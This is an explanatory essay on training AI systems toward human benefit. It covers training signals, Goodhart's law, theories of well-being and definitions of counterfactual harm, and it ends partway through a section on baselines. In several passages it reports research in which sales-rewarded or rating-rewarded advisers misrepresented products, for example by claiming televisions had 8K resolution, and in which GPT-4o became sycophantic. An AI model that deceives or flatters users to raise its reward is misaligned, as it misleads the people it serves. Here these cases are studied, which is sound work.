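# Human Benefit as a Training Objective for AI Systems

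## The proposal and how training signals work

Some researchers propose training AI systems to benefit people. Most widely used AI systems learn by producing outputs and receiving scores, which reflect whether a person liked the output, whether it passed some check, or whether it beat a rival's output. Under the proposal, the score would reflect how much the system's actions improve a person's life. These researchers call this benefit, well-being or flourishing. Philosophers disagree about what it consists of, and engineers disagree about whether anyone can measure it.

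The training signal is the number or comparison used to decide which of a learning system's outputs to make more likely. The objective is the quantity that training pushes the system to increase. Developers choose the signal, but the resulting objective may differ from the one they intended.

### A shopping adviser under three signals

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,536 chatbot answers to product queries and found that ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference in 79% of the answers that recommended a product. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) instructed chatbots to promote e-books that the researchers had randomly marked as sponsored. With the chatbots, 61.2% of participants picked a sponsored book, compared with 22.4% when a search engine ranked those books high. A training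 signal can create a similar tendency to promote products without anyone writing an instruction.

Suppose the shop rewards its adviser for sales. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this with two small open models, Qwen and Llama. Each model wrote pairs of pitches for electronics from Amazon, twenty simulated customers voted on each pair, and the model then trained on the winners. After training, Llama won 56.3% of contests against its untrained version, while the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.41%. Qwen gained almost nothing in sales (50.1%), yet its rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. False claims became more common from a low base, but Llama's increase was far too small to account for its extra sales, so most of what it learned was some other kind of persuasion.

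*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a vendor's trial of a sales agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations, partly by favouring replies that came just before a customer moved towards buying. The training also included 34,000 examples that taught limits, such as making no claim absent from the catalogue. Across 85 shopping and travel sites, the agent raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with having no agent. Returns did not rise, and auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of its turns, against 0.56% for a general-purpose model in the same interface. Tannenbaum runs the company that operates the agent and claims no independent review, and a filter checked both agents' statements about prices and policies before customers saw them. A more informative secondary result comes from a version trained without the 34,000 examples. It scored slightly higher on a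 sales benchmark, but on a test of following store policy it completed 58% of tasks, against 73% for the full version and 65% for the starting model. On those figures, the sales signal made the model worse at following policy, and the extra examples more than made up for this.

Now suppose the shop asks customers for a rating at the end of the chat and rewards the adviser for high ones. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated this case in *RLHS*. Their adviser had a table of features and prices for three products, which the shopper could not see and had to ask about. A larger language model played both shopper and rater. As training went on, satisfaction rose but the shoppers' purchases got worse. In one example, a shopper needed a television with 8K resolution. None of the three had it, but the trained adviser listed two of them as 8K models.

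*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by much the same team, counted such claims. When the adviser had no information about the feature the shopper wanted, it claimed that the cheapest product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. When its table showed that the feature was missing, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also extracted the probability that the model assigned to each claim being true. They concluded that training had weakened the link between those probabilities and the model's claims more than it had confused the model about the facts.

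To reward the adviser for how the purchase turned out, the *RLHS* team postponed the rating. The simulated shopper bought something, learned whether it met the requirement, and only then gave feedback. The team then recruited 200 people online to deal with either the adviser trained on immediate ratings or the one trained on delayed ones. At the end of the chat the two groups were about equally content, at 3.74 and 3.69 on a five-point scale. Once people learned what they had bought, the averages were 2.65 and 3.71, and the regret rate was 64% against 23%. The researchers also scored each result directly:

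- Buying nothing counted as 0.
- Buying a product that lacked the required feature counted as −1.
- Buying a suitable product earned up to 1, depending on how close the price came to the cheapest suitable option.

Shoppers scored 0.43 on average with advisers trained on delayed ratings. With advisers trained on immediate ratings, they scored −0.16, which is worse than buying nothing. The score measures benefit narrowly, though. A language model supplied both the training feedback and the outcomes, and a purchase counted as good if the product had one required feature at a good price. The score did not consider whether the shopper needed a television at all.

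### From a score to a changed model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that convert a text into a probability for each possible next word. Developers first set the parameters by having the model predict enormous amounts of existing text, and then have it imitate good answers. The next stage, called reinforcement learning, uses scores. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes how this stage works in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its account of a training mistake. The developers give the model a prompt, the model writes responses, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely.

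A toy calculation shows what the update does. Suppose a shopper asks whether any television on the list has 8K resolution, and none has. The model can give two replies: "none does", with probability 0.8, or "option A does", with probability 0.2. Raters give the honest reply a 3 and the false one a 4, so the average score, weighted by probability, is 3.2. A standard update changes each reply's weight (the logarithm of its relative likelihood) by

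probability × (score − average score) × step size.

With a step size of 1, the honest reply's weight changes by 0.8 × (3 − 3.2) = −0.16 and the false reply's by 0.2 × (4 − 3.2) = +0.16. The probability of the false reply rises from 20% to about 26%. The next round shifts the weights in the same direction, and after enough rounds the model almost never gives the honest reply. Truth affects the update only through the scores. If the raters had waited for the television to arrive, the order of the scores would presumably have been reversed, and the same formula would have made the false reply rare instead.

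Each training update changes parameters that the model also uses for other subjects, so a signal from one task can change behaviour elsewhere. *RLHS* used only shopping conversations for training, yet accuracy on a general question-answering test of hallucination (confident invention) fell from 0.41 to 0.38 after training on immediate ratings and rose from 0.41 to 0.52 after training on delayed ones.

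Methods differ in where the score comes from. El and Zou used one of the simplest arrangements, which keeps the winning output of each pair, discards the loser and trains the model to reproduce the winner. Chatbot developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its classic form, raters read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. People cannot read the millions of responses that training generates, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It assigns each response a number r, usually on the assumption that

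P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores mean that either response has an even chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead means about a 73% chance for the higher-scoring one. The reward model then replaces the raters in scoring new responses, and the main model is trained to get high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. A newer variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the main model directly on the comparisons. The *RLHS* team used this method to train the advisers in its human study.

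Companies combine several training signals, and the mix affects how a model behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, giving agreement and praise that the evidence did not justify. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the primary signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The model had generally done well in the company's offline tests, and trial users had liked it. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the release.

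For some tasks, a program can supply the score by comparing a mathematical answer with the key or running code against a set of tests. Training on these scores removes the influence of a rater's mood, but the scores measure only what the program checks. Code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected values will pass even if it fails on other inputs. Similarly, a shop that checked its adviser's statements against the catalogue would probably get a more truthful adviser, but it would not learn whether the customer was glad of the purchase a year later.

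### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters. The rating at the end of a chat is a proxy for how much the chat helped the user, and a reward model's score is a proxy for that rating, so RLHF usually trains on a proxy for a proxy. Proxies are often good enough. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a machine-learning conference, accepts immediate preference as a reasonable objective for coding, summarising and retrieval, where a user can judge success almost at once. Its concern is personal advice, where what someone wants to hear often differs from what serves them.

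Goodhart's law holds that a measure that becomes a target tends to stop tracking what it measured. The human study in *RLHS* gives a small example. Among people who used the adviser trained on delayed ratings, satisfaction at the end of the chat correlated with how well they had done. Among those who used the adviser trained on immediate ratings, there was no significant correlation. Both groups answered on the same five-point scale, but the second adviser had been trained directly to raise that kind of rating, and a high rating no longer indicated much about the purchase.

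The corresponding behaviour in the system is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the designers wanted. The invented 8K televisions are one example, and sycophancy is another. Both are also deception in a sense that researchers can test, which is causing a false belief because it serves the objective. This definition makes no claim about conscious intent. Whether a behaviour counts as reward hacking depends on whose purpose it is judged against. If a shop wants only sales, an adviser that sells by misdescribing the goods has done what the shop rewarded and failed only the customer, who would not be helped by a more accurate measure of sales.

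### The proposal

Several groups have urged developers to change the objective in different ways. In The Boston Globe's *Don't stop AI R&D, redirect it* (2023), Preston Estep and three fellow directors of the Mind First Foundation, a nonprofit, called for a shift from training against adversaries towards training for cooperation. In *If We Succeed* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues against giving machines a fixed goal and for machines that pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. Anderson and colleagues ask providers to offer at least one opt-in mode optimised for users' long-term well-being. In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues want human flourishing to be a technical target alongside safety, but they warn against treating well-being as a single quantity to maximise.

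The plainest form of the proposal, to reward benefit instead of competitive success, consists of three claims that can be true or false separately:

1. Rewarding a system for winning encourages deception.
2. People can specify and measure benefit well enough to train on it.
3. A system trained on benefit would avoid the trouble.

The shopping experiments partly support the claim about winning, but they also show that deception can increase without competition. The adviser trained on customer ratings made many more false claims after training, even though it had no rival seller to beat. The studies used different models and tests, so their rates cannot be compared directly. Still, a developer who removed every contest from training but kept the customer ratings would remove only one source of deception. If Tannenbaum's figures hold up, his constraint examples also suggest a less demanding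 remedy, which is to keep the competitive objective and train in limits on how the system may pursue it.

The simulated shop made measurement easy by design, because each shopper had one stated requirement and the experimenters knew the answer. Anderson and colleagues point out that the outcomes that matter for well-being arrive late and are hard to observe at scale, so training falls back on plentiful signals such as engagement. They suggest instead measuring outcomes such as reduced regret and sustained progress towards a person's goals, which would require following people up for days or weeks.

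Even a good measure of benefit would not settle the last claim, because the measure is still a proxy, and training would optimize for it as for any other proxy. A customer's verdict on a television after a month is better evidence of benefit than their verdict at the time of purchase. But an AI adviser that talks to the customer throughout that month could raise its score either by recommending a better television or by persuading the customer that the one they bought is fine.

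## What makes someone's life better

Suppose the adviser talks a customer into liking a mediocre television, and she is content at the end of the month. Whether she is better off depends on what well-being consists of, which is a separate question from what causes it. Heathwood points out in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* that clean water and house fires matter to people only through their effects. A theory of well-being identifies what is good or bad for a person in itself.

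*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), sorts theories of what makes someone's life better into three kinds, and most philosophers still use this scheme. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the one that best fulfils their desires. On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. A developer who rewards an AI system for benefiting people chooses among these theories, knowingly or not, because each requires different data.

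### Hedonism

Jeremy Bentham's hedonism, the simplest kind, measures the value of an experience by its intensity and duration, with pleasure adding to the total and pain subtracting from it. A training signal built on it would sum measurements of how a person feels from moment to moment. On this view, a barely conscious oyster with faint pleasures would have a better life than a fulfilled human if it lived long enough, an awkward result described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*.

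It is also hard to say what a sensor for pleasure should measure. Parfit compares quenching a thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy, and finds no sensation common to all three. They are alike in that people want them while having them. He therefore favours preference-hedonism over simple hedonism. On this view, one experience is better than another if the person prefers it. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confused and euphoric. According to preference-hedonism he chose the better state, though a sensor for comfort would have scored it lower.

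Someone who trains painfully for a race may resemble Freud if she values the effort itself. If she hates every session and wants only to have run the race, the pain counts against her training, and the signal rewards training only if the finish and the fitness feel good enough for long enough to outweigh it. For a smoker who dislikes his habit, the signal adds the pleasure of each cigarette and subtracts the misery of any illness, and it counts his dislike only as far as it feels bad. If hardship has taught someone to want little and she is cheerful about it, her score leaves almost no room for improvement.

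Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known objection to hedonism. The machine would give a person whatever experiences she most values, such as writing a great novel, for the rest of her life, and she would not know she was on it. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake because people want to do things, as well as feel that they are doing them. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure from activities they value for their own sake, so hedonism itself explains why the machine repels them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism on this case alone. But the reply is little help to a developer, since a signal based only on feelings cannot distinguish a good situation from a convincing illusion of one. A shopper who never discovers that her "8K" television is an ordinary one would score the same as a shopper who got what she asked for.

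### Desire theories

Economists replaced pleasure with preference as their measure of welfare largely for practical reasons. Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, whereas anyone can observe choices and put a price on them. AI developers have the same motive, and a training signal based on the simplest desire theory would record what people choose. The theory also explains why life in the experience machine falls short, because someone who wants to write a novel does not get what she wants by hallucinating that she has written one.

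The desire theory needs several repairs. Parfit imagines meeting a sick stranger, hoping he recovers and never hearing of him again. If the stranger is cured, Parfit's desire is fulfilled, but the cure doesn't seem to benefit Parfit. He therefore suggests counting only desires about one's own life, a view he calls the success theory. Unlike preference-hedonism, this theory implies that undetected deception is bad for anyone who wants not to be deceived. Heathwood, who defends a desire theory, thinks the restriction is too tight, because a team's win seems good for a fan who wanted it, even though her desire is not about her own life.

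Addiction raises a problem for measuring well-being by adding up desires. Parfit imagines someone with a free lifetime supply of a drug that gives no pleasure but causes an intense desire for another dose every morning. If well-being is the sum of fulfilled desires, weighted by strength, taking the drug makes the addict's life go better. Smoking is a milder case. Suppose a smoker satisfies ten cravings a day, each of strength 2, but has an unfulfilled standing wish to quit, of strength 8. His daily total is 20 − 8 = 12, so a system that maximised it would keep him supplied and encourage an eleventh cigarette.

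Parfit prefers to count only global preferences, which concern a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. The smoker's global preference is to quit, and the runner's is to train. Parfit shows that it would not work to simply ignore desires that people would rather not have, because someone in agony would rather not have her desire for the agony to stop, and ignoring that desire would imply that her pain is not bad for her. Clicks and purchases mostly reveal passing desires, so a training signal based on global preferences would have to come from asking people about them. Life satisfaction questionnaires come close to this, and *Life satisfaction theories*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, argues that the view behind them is itself a global desire theory.

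Global preferences still give poor guidance about a person who has learned to want little. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have known misfortune and had little hope may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than people who grew up in comfort. Philosophers call such adjusted wants adaptive preferences. A desire-based signal would score this person near the top if it measured the share of her desires that she fulfils, and a system that can change what people want could exploit that measure by teaching them to want less. A signal that measured the total number of desires she fulfils would score her low, which seems right, but the system could exploit it by giving people cravings and then satisfying them.

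Many desire theorists therefore appeal to what a person would want if fully informed. On this view, staying may not be best for a monk who entered the monastery as a small child and chooses to stay because he cannot picture any other life. But the training signal must then be a prediction of what a hypothetical person would want, which removes most of the economists' practical advantage. Full information also doesn't guarantee sensible desires. John Rawls imagined a very talented person who knows all the alternatives and still wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that counting is best for him, and others conclude that what is good for a person cannot depend only on desires.

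A further question is which desires to use when comparing two lives. Parfit considers an evening spent reading *King Lear* and an evening at a party, either of which he would be glad to have chosen. If only his actual preferences counted, whichever evening he chose would be the better one, so he judges each alternative partly by the preferences he would have in it. Delayed ratings of purchases have a related weakness, because a shopper who is glad she bought her television might have been happier with another. Yet Parfit's method has trouble with Heathwood's case of a billionaire who offers someone a new city, career and circle of friends, none of which she wants, plus a "complacency pill" that will make her want them all. If each life is judged by the desires she would have in it, the life with the pill could easily be rated better.

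### Objective lists

Parfit's examples of objective goods include knowledge, rational activity, the development of one's abilities and being a good parent. His examples of bads include betrayal, manipulation, deception and the loss of liberty or dignity. A signal built on such a list would directly measure whether the person has learned anything, whether her friendships are real and whether anyone has misled her. It would give the answers most people expect in the hard cases. The experience machine supplies neither knowledge nor achievement, the smoker is losing his health, the runner is developing an ability, and the deprived person lacks education and security however content she is.

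This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because whoever writes the list can choose items to fit the cases. Training also needs a single score, which means deciding how much friendship makes up for a given loss of knowledge. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon doubted that any theory would supply such comparisons, because they depend so much on context.

Critics also call objective lists elitist, for implying that things can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. Hybrid theories address this objection by counting an item only when the person also wants it or takes pleasure in it, but this brings back the problem of adaptive preferences. If someone has learned not to want an education, the simplest hybrid theory implies that it would not benefit her unless she came to want or enjoy it. Laukkonen and colleagues' account of flourishing also mixes the theories. It covers health,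 relationships, character, purpose and satisfaction with life, and leaves people to set their own goals.

### One request and six targets

Engineers seldom use the philosophers' three categories. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, found that researchers use values, goals and preferences interchangeably as targets. Gabriel separates six possible targets. To see how they differ, suppose the smoker, who has twice tried to quit and has a baby at home, tells a shopping assistant, "Get me the cheapest cigarettes you can find."

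| Target | What the assistant follows | What it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What he told it to do | Order the lowest-priced packs anywhere, even smuggled ones of a brand he hates |
| Expressed intentions | What he meant | Find a good price at a legal shop for a brand he likes |
| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour shows he prefers | Order his usual brand at full price, because he has never bought the cheapest |
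| Informed preferences | What he would want if rational and informed | Suggest nicotine patches, if knowing the risks and treatments would make him want to quit |
| Interests | What is objectively best for him | Help him to stop, even if he would knowingly choose to smoke |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as he or society defines this | Weigh his freedom to choose against the smoke his baby would breathe |

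Gabriel objects to each. Following instructions literally can produce results the person didn't want, as it did for King Midas, and following intentions is a problem when people intend something foolish or cruel. Revealed preferences reflect addiction, malice and adaptation, and they are missing for rare situations such as emergencies, where they may matter most. Informed preferences avoid mistakes of fact, but a person can still want to harm himself or others. Promoting a person's interests addresses the problem of self-harm, but theft may be in someone's interest without being permissible.

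He settles on values, because moral principles can combine a person's wishes with limits that protect others. That leaves open whose principles to use. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) also objects that his definition of values is too vague to put into practice. It instead defines values as the criteria people use in making choices, excluding criteria that are merely instrumental.

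### The dispute over preferences

In practice, developers rely heavily on preferences, including those they infer from clicks, although, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes, preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant, however well anyone measures them. Their case has three main premises:

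1. People construct preferences from reasons and values. A preference only ranks options, so without the reasons behind it a system cannot tell how it extends to new situations.
2. Some values do not trade off against each other. A person choosing between a democracy where she risks poverty and a secure life without political freedom may prefer neither, without being indifferent. A single score forces a ranking.
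3. Preferences change. When the change comes from learning, a system can aim at what the person would want once informed. When it comes from adaptation or a deliberate change of life, nothing in the preferences settles which of them to serve.

They also criticise the way systems infer preferences from behaviour. The formula that reward models use to predict a rater's choice is the two-option case of Boltzmann rationality, on which

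P(choice) ∝ e^(β × expected utility of the choice).

A larger β means more consistent choices, and when β is zero, choices are random. The model represents mistakes only as random noise, but people also err systematically, for example by weighing losses more heavily than gains. The smoker's purchases could equally come from a man who loves smoking or one who hates it but cannot stop. In principle, they could even come from someone who reliably picks what he likes least.

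Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training general assistants to meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits when it is uncertain what its user wants, does not pretend to know which of two incomparable options is better, puts the user's values ahead of a passing request, and refuses to harm others. They think current practice is already closer to this than its vocabulary suggests, because raters in RLHF mostly judge whether a reply is helpful or truthful rather than report their own desires. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept single-number rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people will trade quality against price.

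Defenders have a good answer to the part of this criticism that concerns the mathematics of reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that a reward function can encode any of Gabriel's six targets with minor changes. It can also express any desired behaviour, although the reward may have to depend on past events as well as the current state, as it would for keeping a promise. This flexibility does not show that a reward function should encode preferences.

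A better defence of desire theories is about who decides what is good for a person. Parfit observes that these theories describe a person's interests without appealing to facts about value, so a developer who relies on them need not decide what a good life is. Most of the counterexamples involve momentary or ill-informed preferences, and the smoker, for example, already has a global preference to quit. Anyone who overrides a preference that is both global and informed has to claim to know better than the person who holds it, which raises worries about paternalism. The standards for a good assistant may depend on preferences too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to agree on those standards, and it is hard to see how people could do that without consulting their preferences.

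Adaptive preferences are the hardest case for this defence, because it is unclear what someone would want without the conditions that shaped her. It therefore seems safer to treat preferences as evidence of what benefits someone than as the definition of benefit. The two sides differ only modestly in practice, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect an assistant to learn what each user prefers.

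### Which human values to learn from

If we use people as evidence of what makes their lives better, we have to decide which of their ways of valuing things to consult. Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, lists four: choices, conscious attitudes such as desires and beliefs about what is good, values that the brain assigns to actions below awareness, and basic dispositions to treat stimuli as valuable. These can conflict, as when a smoker chooses cigarettes but believes that he should not. Butlin judges a target by whether a life that scores highly on it would be good for the person living it.

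He applies the test to the human reward function, an innate disposition that determines which stimuli count as good or bad when a person learns what else to value. Food and some social contact count as good, and injury counts as bad, but people have to learn to value ice cream or a particular friend. A life rich in this kind of reward might be fairly good. It would include food, little physical suffering and, if social reward depends on real relationships, genuine friendship. If progress in learning is itself rewarding, as some researchers think, such a life would also include knowledge and skill.

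Butlin gives three reasons to doubt the theory. The brain generates its own reward signals, so stimulating it directly might produce a high score. If reward is simply pleasure, life on the experience machine would score highly too. And people seem to learn values through several systems, which may have different reward functions, or none that fits the theory.

### Confusing means with ends

Even an honest, well-informed choice is ambiguous. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example in which Alice picks vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and eats them for her health.

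Marklund and colleagues construct a case where this mistake is disastrous, even though it sounds minor. An agent moves between three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, and the agent usually waits there a long time before it can leave. The next state, the means, gives a reward of −1. From there the agent can move to the goal or choose to stay forever. The goal gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state. The three states could represent a runner's ordinary life, a painful period of training and a race.

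Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives M/20 at the means, because people kept choosing to go there when they were observed pursuing the goal. Let M = 100 and the average wait be 98 steps, so a full cycle averages 100 steps.

| Behaviour | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going round to the goal | (−1 + 100) / 100 = 0.99 | (5 + 100) / 100 = 1.05 |
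| Stay at the means | −1 | 5 |

An agent trained on the learned reward stays at the means, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average. A coach who acted this way would keep the runner in painful training and never let her race.

Marklund and colleagues describe the error with a parameter β, unrelated to the one in the choice formula. Up to shifting and rescaling, the learned reward equals

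(1 − β) × true reward + β × value,

where the value of a state is the future reward it leads to, measured relative to the long-run average. For any fixed β above zero, however small, a large enough prize and a long enough wait produce the same failure. A second theorem explains how the error can arise from ordinary data. People choose partly by what they expect to happen next, while a common method of reward learning assumes that they judge only the rewards in the stretch of behaviour they are shown. If they compare single steps, and the data are unlimited and varied enough, the method learns value alone, which is complete confusion of means with ends. In the example, with its 98-step wait, any prize above about 1.01 is then enough to trap the agent.

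The second theorem applies to environments in general, but the proofs that the confusion leads to disaster cover only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of the confusion to be too strict for real settings, but they point to a similar failure in earlier experiments with Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward had to use a ladder on its way to a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there because the learned reward was already high.

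Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often begin treatment by asking patients to resist a compulsion for about a minute, then lengthen the time as patients improve. A reward function learned from professional transcripts might reward each short success but give nothing more once the patient is cured, so the system could repeat the first exercise indefinitely. A responsible company would notice and correct this, but they warn that the system might then get stuck on another step in the treatment.

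## Choosing the baseline against which benefit is counted

A patient who takes a pill and recovers has benefited from it only if she would have done worse without it. A theory of well-being lets a developer judge how well her life is going now, but to measure benefit, the developer must also estimate how it would have gone otherwise. This alternative is the baseline, and the same action can count as a benefit, a harm or neither, depending on which baseline the developer picks.

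### Two drugs with the same survival rate

Suppose that without treatment, 50 of every 100 patients with a disease recover and the other 50 die. Drug A saves 20 of those who would have died and harms nobody. Drug B saves 35 of them but kills 15 who would have recovered. With either drug 70 patients live, so a training signal of 1 for each survivor and 0 for each death averages 0.70 for both and does not train a system to prefer either one.

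Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a similar pair of treatments and say that doctors systematically favour the harmless one. They build on a standard philosophical account, on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it and benefits her if she would have been worse off. They compare the action with a default action, which may be doing nothing but need not be:

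harm = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

benefit = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(a, x, y) − U(ā, x, y*))

Here a is the action, x is the circumstances, y is the outcome, and U is a number for how good the result is for the person. The default action is ā, and y* is an outcome it might have produced. The sum covers all such outcomes and weights each by its probability given what actually happened.

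When the default is to leave the patient untreated, drug A has an expected benefit of 0.20 and an expected harm of 0, while drug B has an expected benefit of 0.35 and an expected harm of 0.15. Benefit minus harm is 0.20 for both. Richens and colleagues prove that this difference always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, so a system that maximises expected utility will accept any amount of extra harm that comes with an equal amount of extra benefit. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract λ × harm from the utility, where λ sets how strongly the system avoids harm. Both drugs have an expected utility of 0.70, but with λ = 1, drug A still scores 0.70 and drug B scores 0.55.

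Some statisticians would object to this penalty. A patient who doesn't know how she will respond has a 70% chance of living with either drug, so it is not obvious why she should prefer one. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a dispute about this in precision medicine. Dawid and Senn defend the usual practice of deciding by the average effect, while Mueller and Pearl want to give harm extra weight.

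Where the penalty does matter, it may reduce the benefit only slightly. Richens and colleagues applied it to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data. The dose that most improved average symptoms was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ = 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. In the model, lowering the dose could remove 90% of the expected harm while reducing average improvement by 2%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses, which researchers cannot observe in any trial.

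### Why outcome data are not enough

Trials of drug A and drug B would both show 50% of untreated patients and 70% of treated patients surviving. From those figures alone, each drug could have killed anywhere from 0 to 30 of every 100 patients treated, because the 30 who died might all have recovered without it. When the true causes are unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest penalising the largest harm consistent with the data. This is safe, but it gives both drugs the same penalty.

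Their main theorem generalises the problem. They call an objective factual if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, as ordinary rewards and ratings do. An action causes needless harm if another action would have been at least as good on average and less harmful. The theorem assumes that outcomes matter enough that, for the default and two other actions, the best result of each beats the worst result of the others. Under that assumption, maximising any factual objective can cause needless harm after some change in the environment, even if the system is retrained there, while maximising the harm-penalised objective never does.

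A factual objective can favour the more harmful of two drugs, as an example with two imaginary hospitals shows. At the first, drug A is harmless and drug B kills 15 patients in 100. At the second, the patients' biology differs, so drug A kills 15 in 100 and drug B is harmless. Since 70% of patients survive on each drug at both hospitals, a factual objective must rank the drugs the same way at both, and whichever drug it favours will be the harmful one at one of them. A developer who noticed the problem at the first hospital could add a penalty for deaths after drug B, but the penalty would steer the second hospital towards drug A, which kills patients there.

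The theorem shows that such environments exist, but not how often a system would encounter one. Anyone who thinks only averages matter will see no mistake at either hospital. The remedy also requires a causal model of how each patient's outcome depends on the treatment and on hidden traits, and the penalty will be wrong if that model is wrong.

General caution does not solve the problem either. In another of Richens and colleagues' examples, Alice has invested $80 and her AI assistant can adjust the investment. An assistant that penalizes variation in her returns rescales or cancels the investment, but never makes a trade that would add a guaranteed $10, because that trade leaves the variation unchanged. An assistant that penalizes harm strongly enough makes the trade, because Alice cannot end up worse off than if it had left her money alone.

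### A rival definition of harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility, which is roughly the level of well-being a person can reasonably expect. On their definition, an action harms someone if

1. the outcome is worse for her than the default, and
2. the action, compared with some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one.

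The causation test used by Beckers and colleagues can hold some facts fixed while changing the action. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack, and a cannonball that would have killed him anyway hits him a millisecond later. On the simple counterfactual account, the heart attack did not harm him. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, so he would have lived without the heart attack, which means the heart attack harmed him.

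The verdict also depends on which alternatives the model includes. In one example, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, and its driver, Bob, is hurt. If the only alternative was a worse crash, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have avoided both crashes. If the model includes that option, the car strictly harmed him.

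The two definitions give different numbers for Richens and colleagues' original treatments. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Richens and colleagues count 0% of patients as harmed by the first treatment and 10% by the second. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues count 16% and 20%, because they compare each treatment with every alternative and take a cure as the default. The 16% are the patients who die on the first treatment but would have lived on the second.

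By the same method, drugs A and B would harm equal numbers of patients, provided that the disease causes the other 15 deaths on drug B. Thirty patients die on each drug, so the number who die on A but would have lived on B equals the number who die on B but would have lived on A. For these drugs, comparing every option therefore removes the distinction between killing a patient and failing to save one.

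Beckers and colleagues make the good objection that, under the no-treatment default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. How strong this objection is depends on the weight λ that the signal gives to harm. If drug B is the only drug available, treating everyone scores 0.70 − 0.15λ and treating nobody scores 0.50, so the system withholds the drug only when λ exceeds about 1.33.

Richens and colleagues answer with the example of a drowning soldier. If his officer tries to rescue him, one enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier, and if the officer stays put, a second one will. The officer stays put and the soldier dies. Under the rival definition, one can hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire and conclude that the officer harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died either way.

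Neither definition supplies its own baseline. Beckers and colleagues point out that withholding a tip plausibly harms a waiter in the United States, where he can expect one, but not in European countries where he cannot. A developer must similarly judge what users can expect from an assistant.

### Three baselines and the behaviour they reward

A developer might compare the outcome with what would have happened if the system had done nothing, with what the usual standard of care would have achieved, or with the person's state beforehand. The choice of baseline changes the measured benefit in three kinds of case.

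In a case of pre-emption, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them. In a case of omission, a patient dies after a doctor on duty and a passer-by both fail to treat him. In a third case, a helper first lets things get worse. A monitoring system detects an infection in a patient whose well-being is 80 out of 100. Prompt treatment keeps her at 80. Without treatment, she falls to 40 after one week and 20 after two. If the system waits a week before treating her, she recovers to 70 by the end of the second week.

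| Case | No action | Usual standard | State just beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice steals the clubs first | No harm | No harm | Harm |
| The doctor does nothing | No harm | Harm | Harm |
| The passer-by does nothing | No harm | No harm | Harm |
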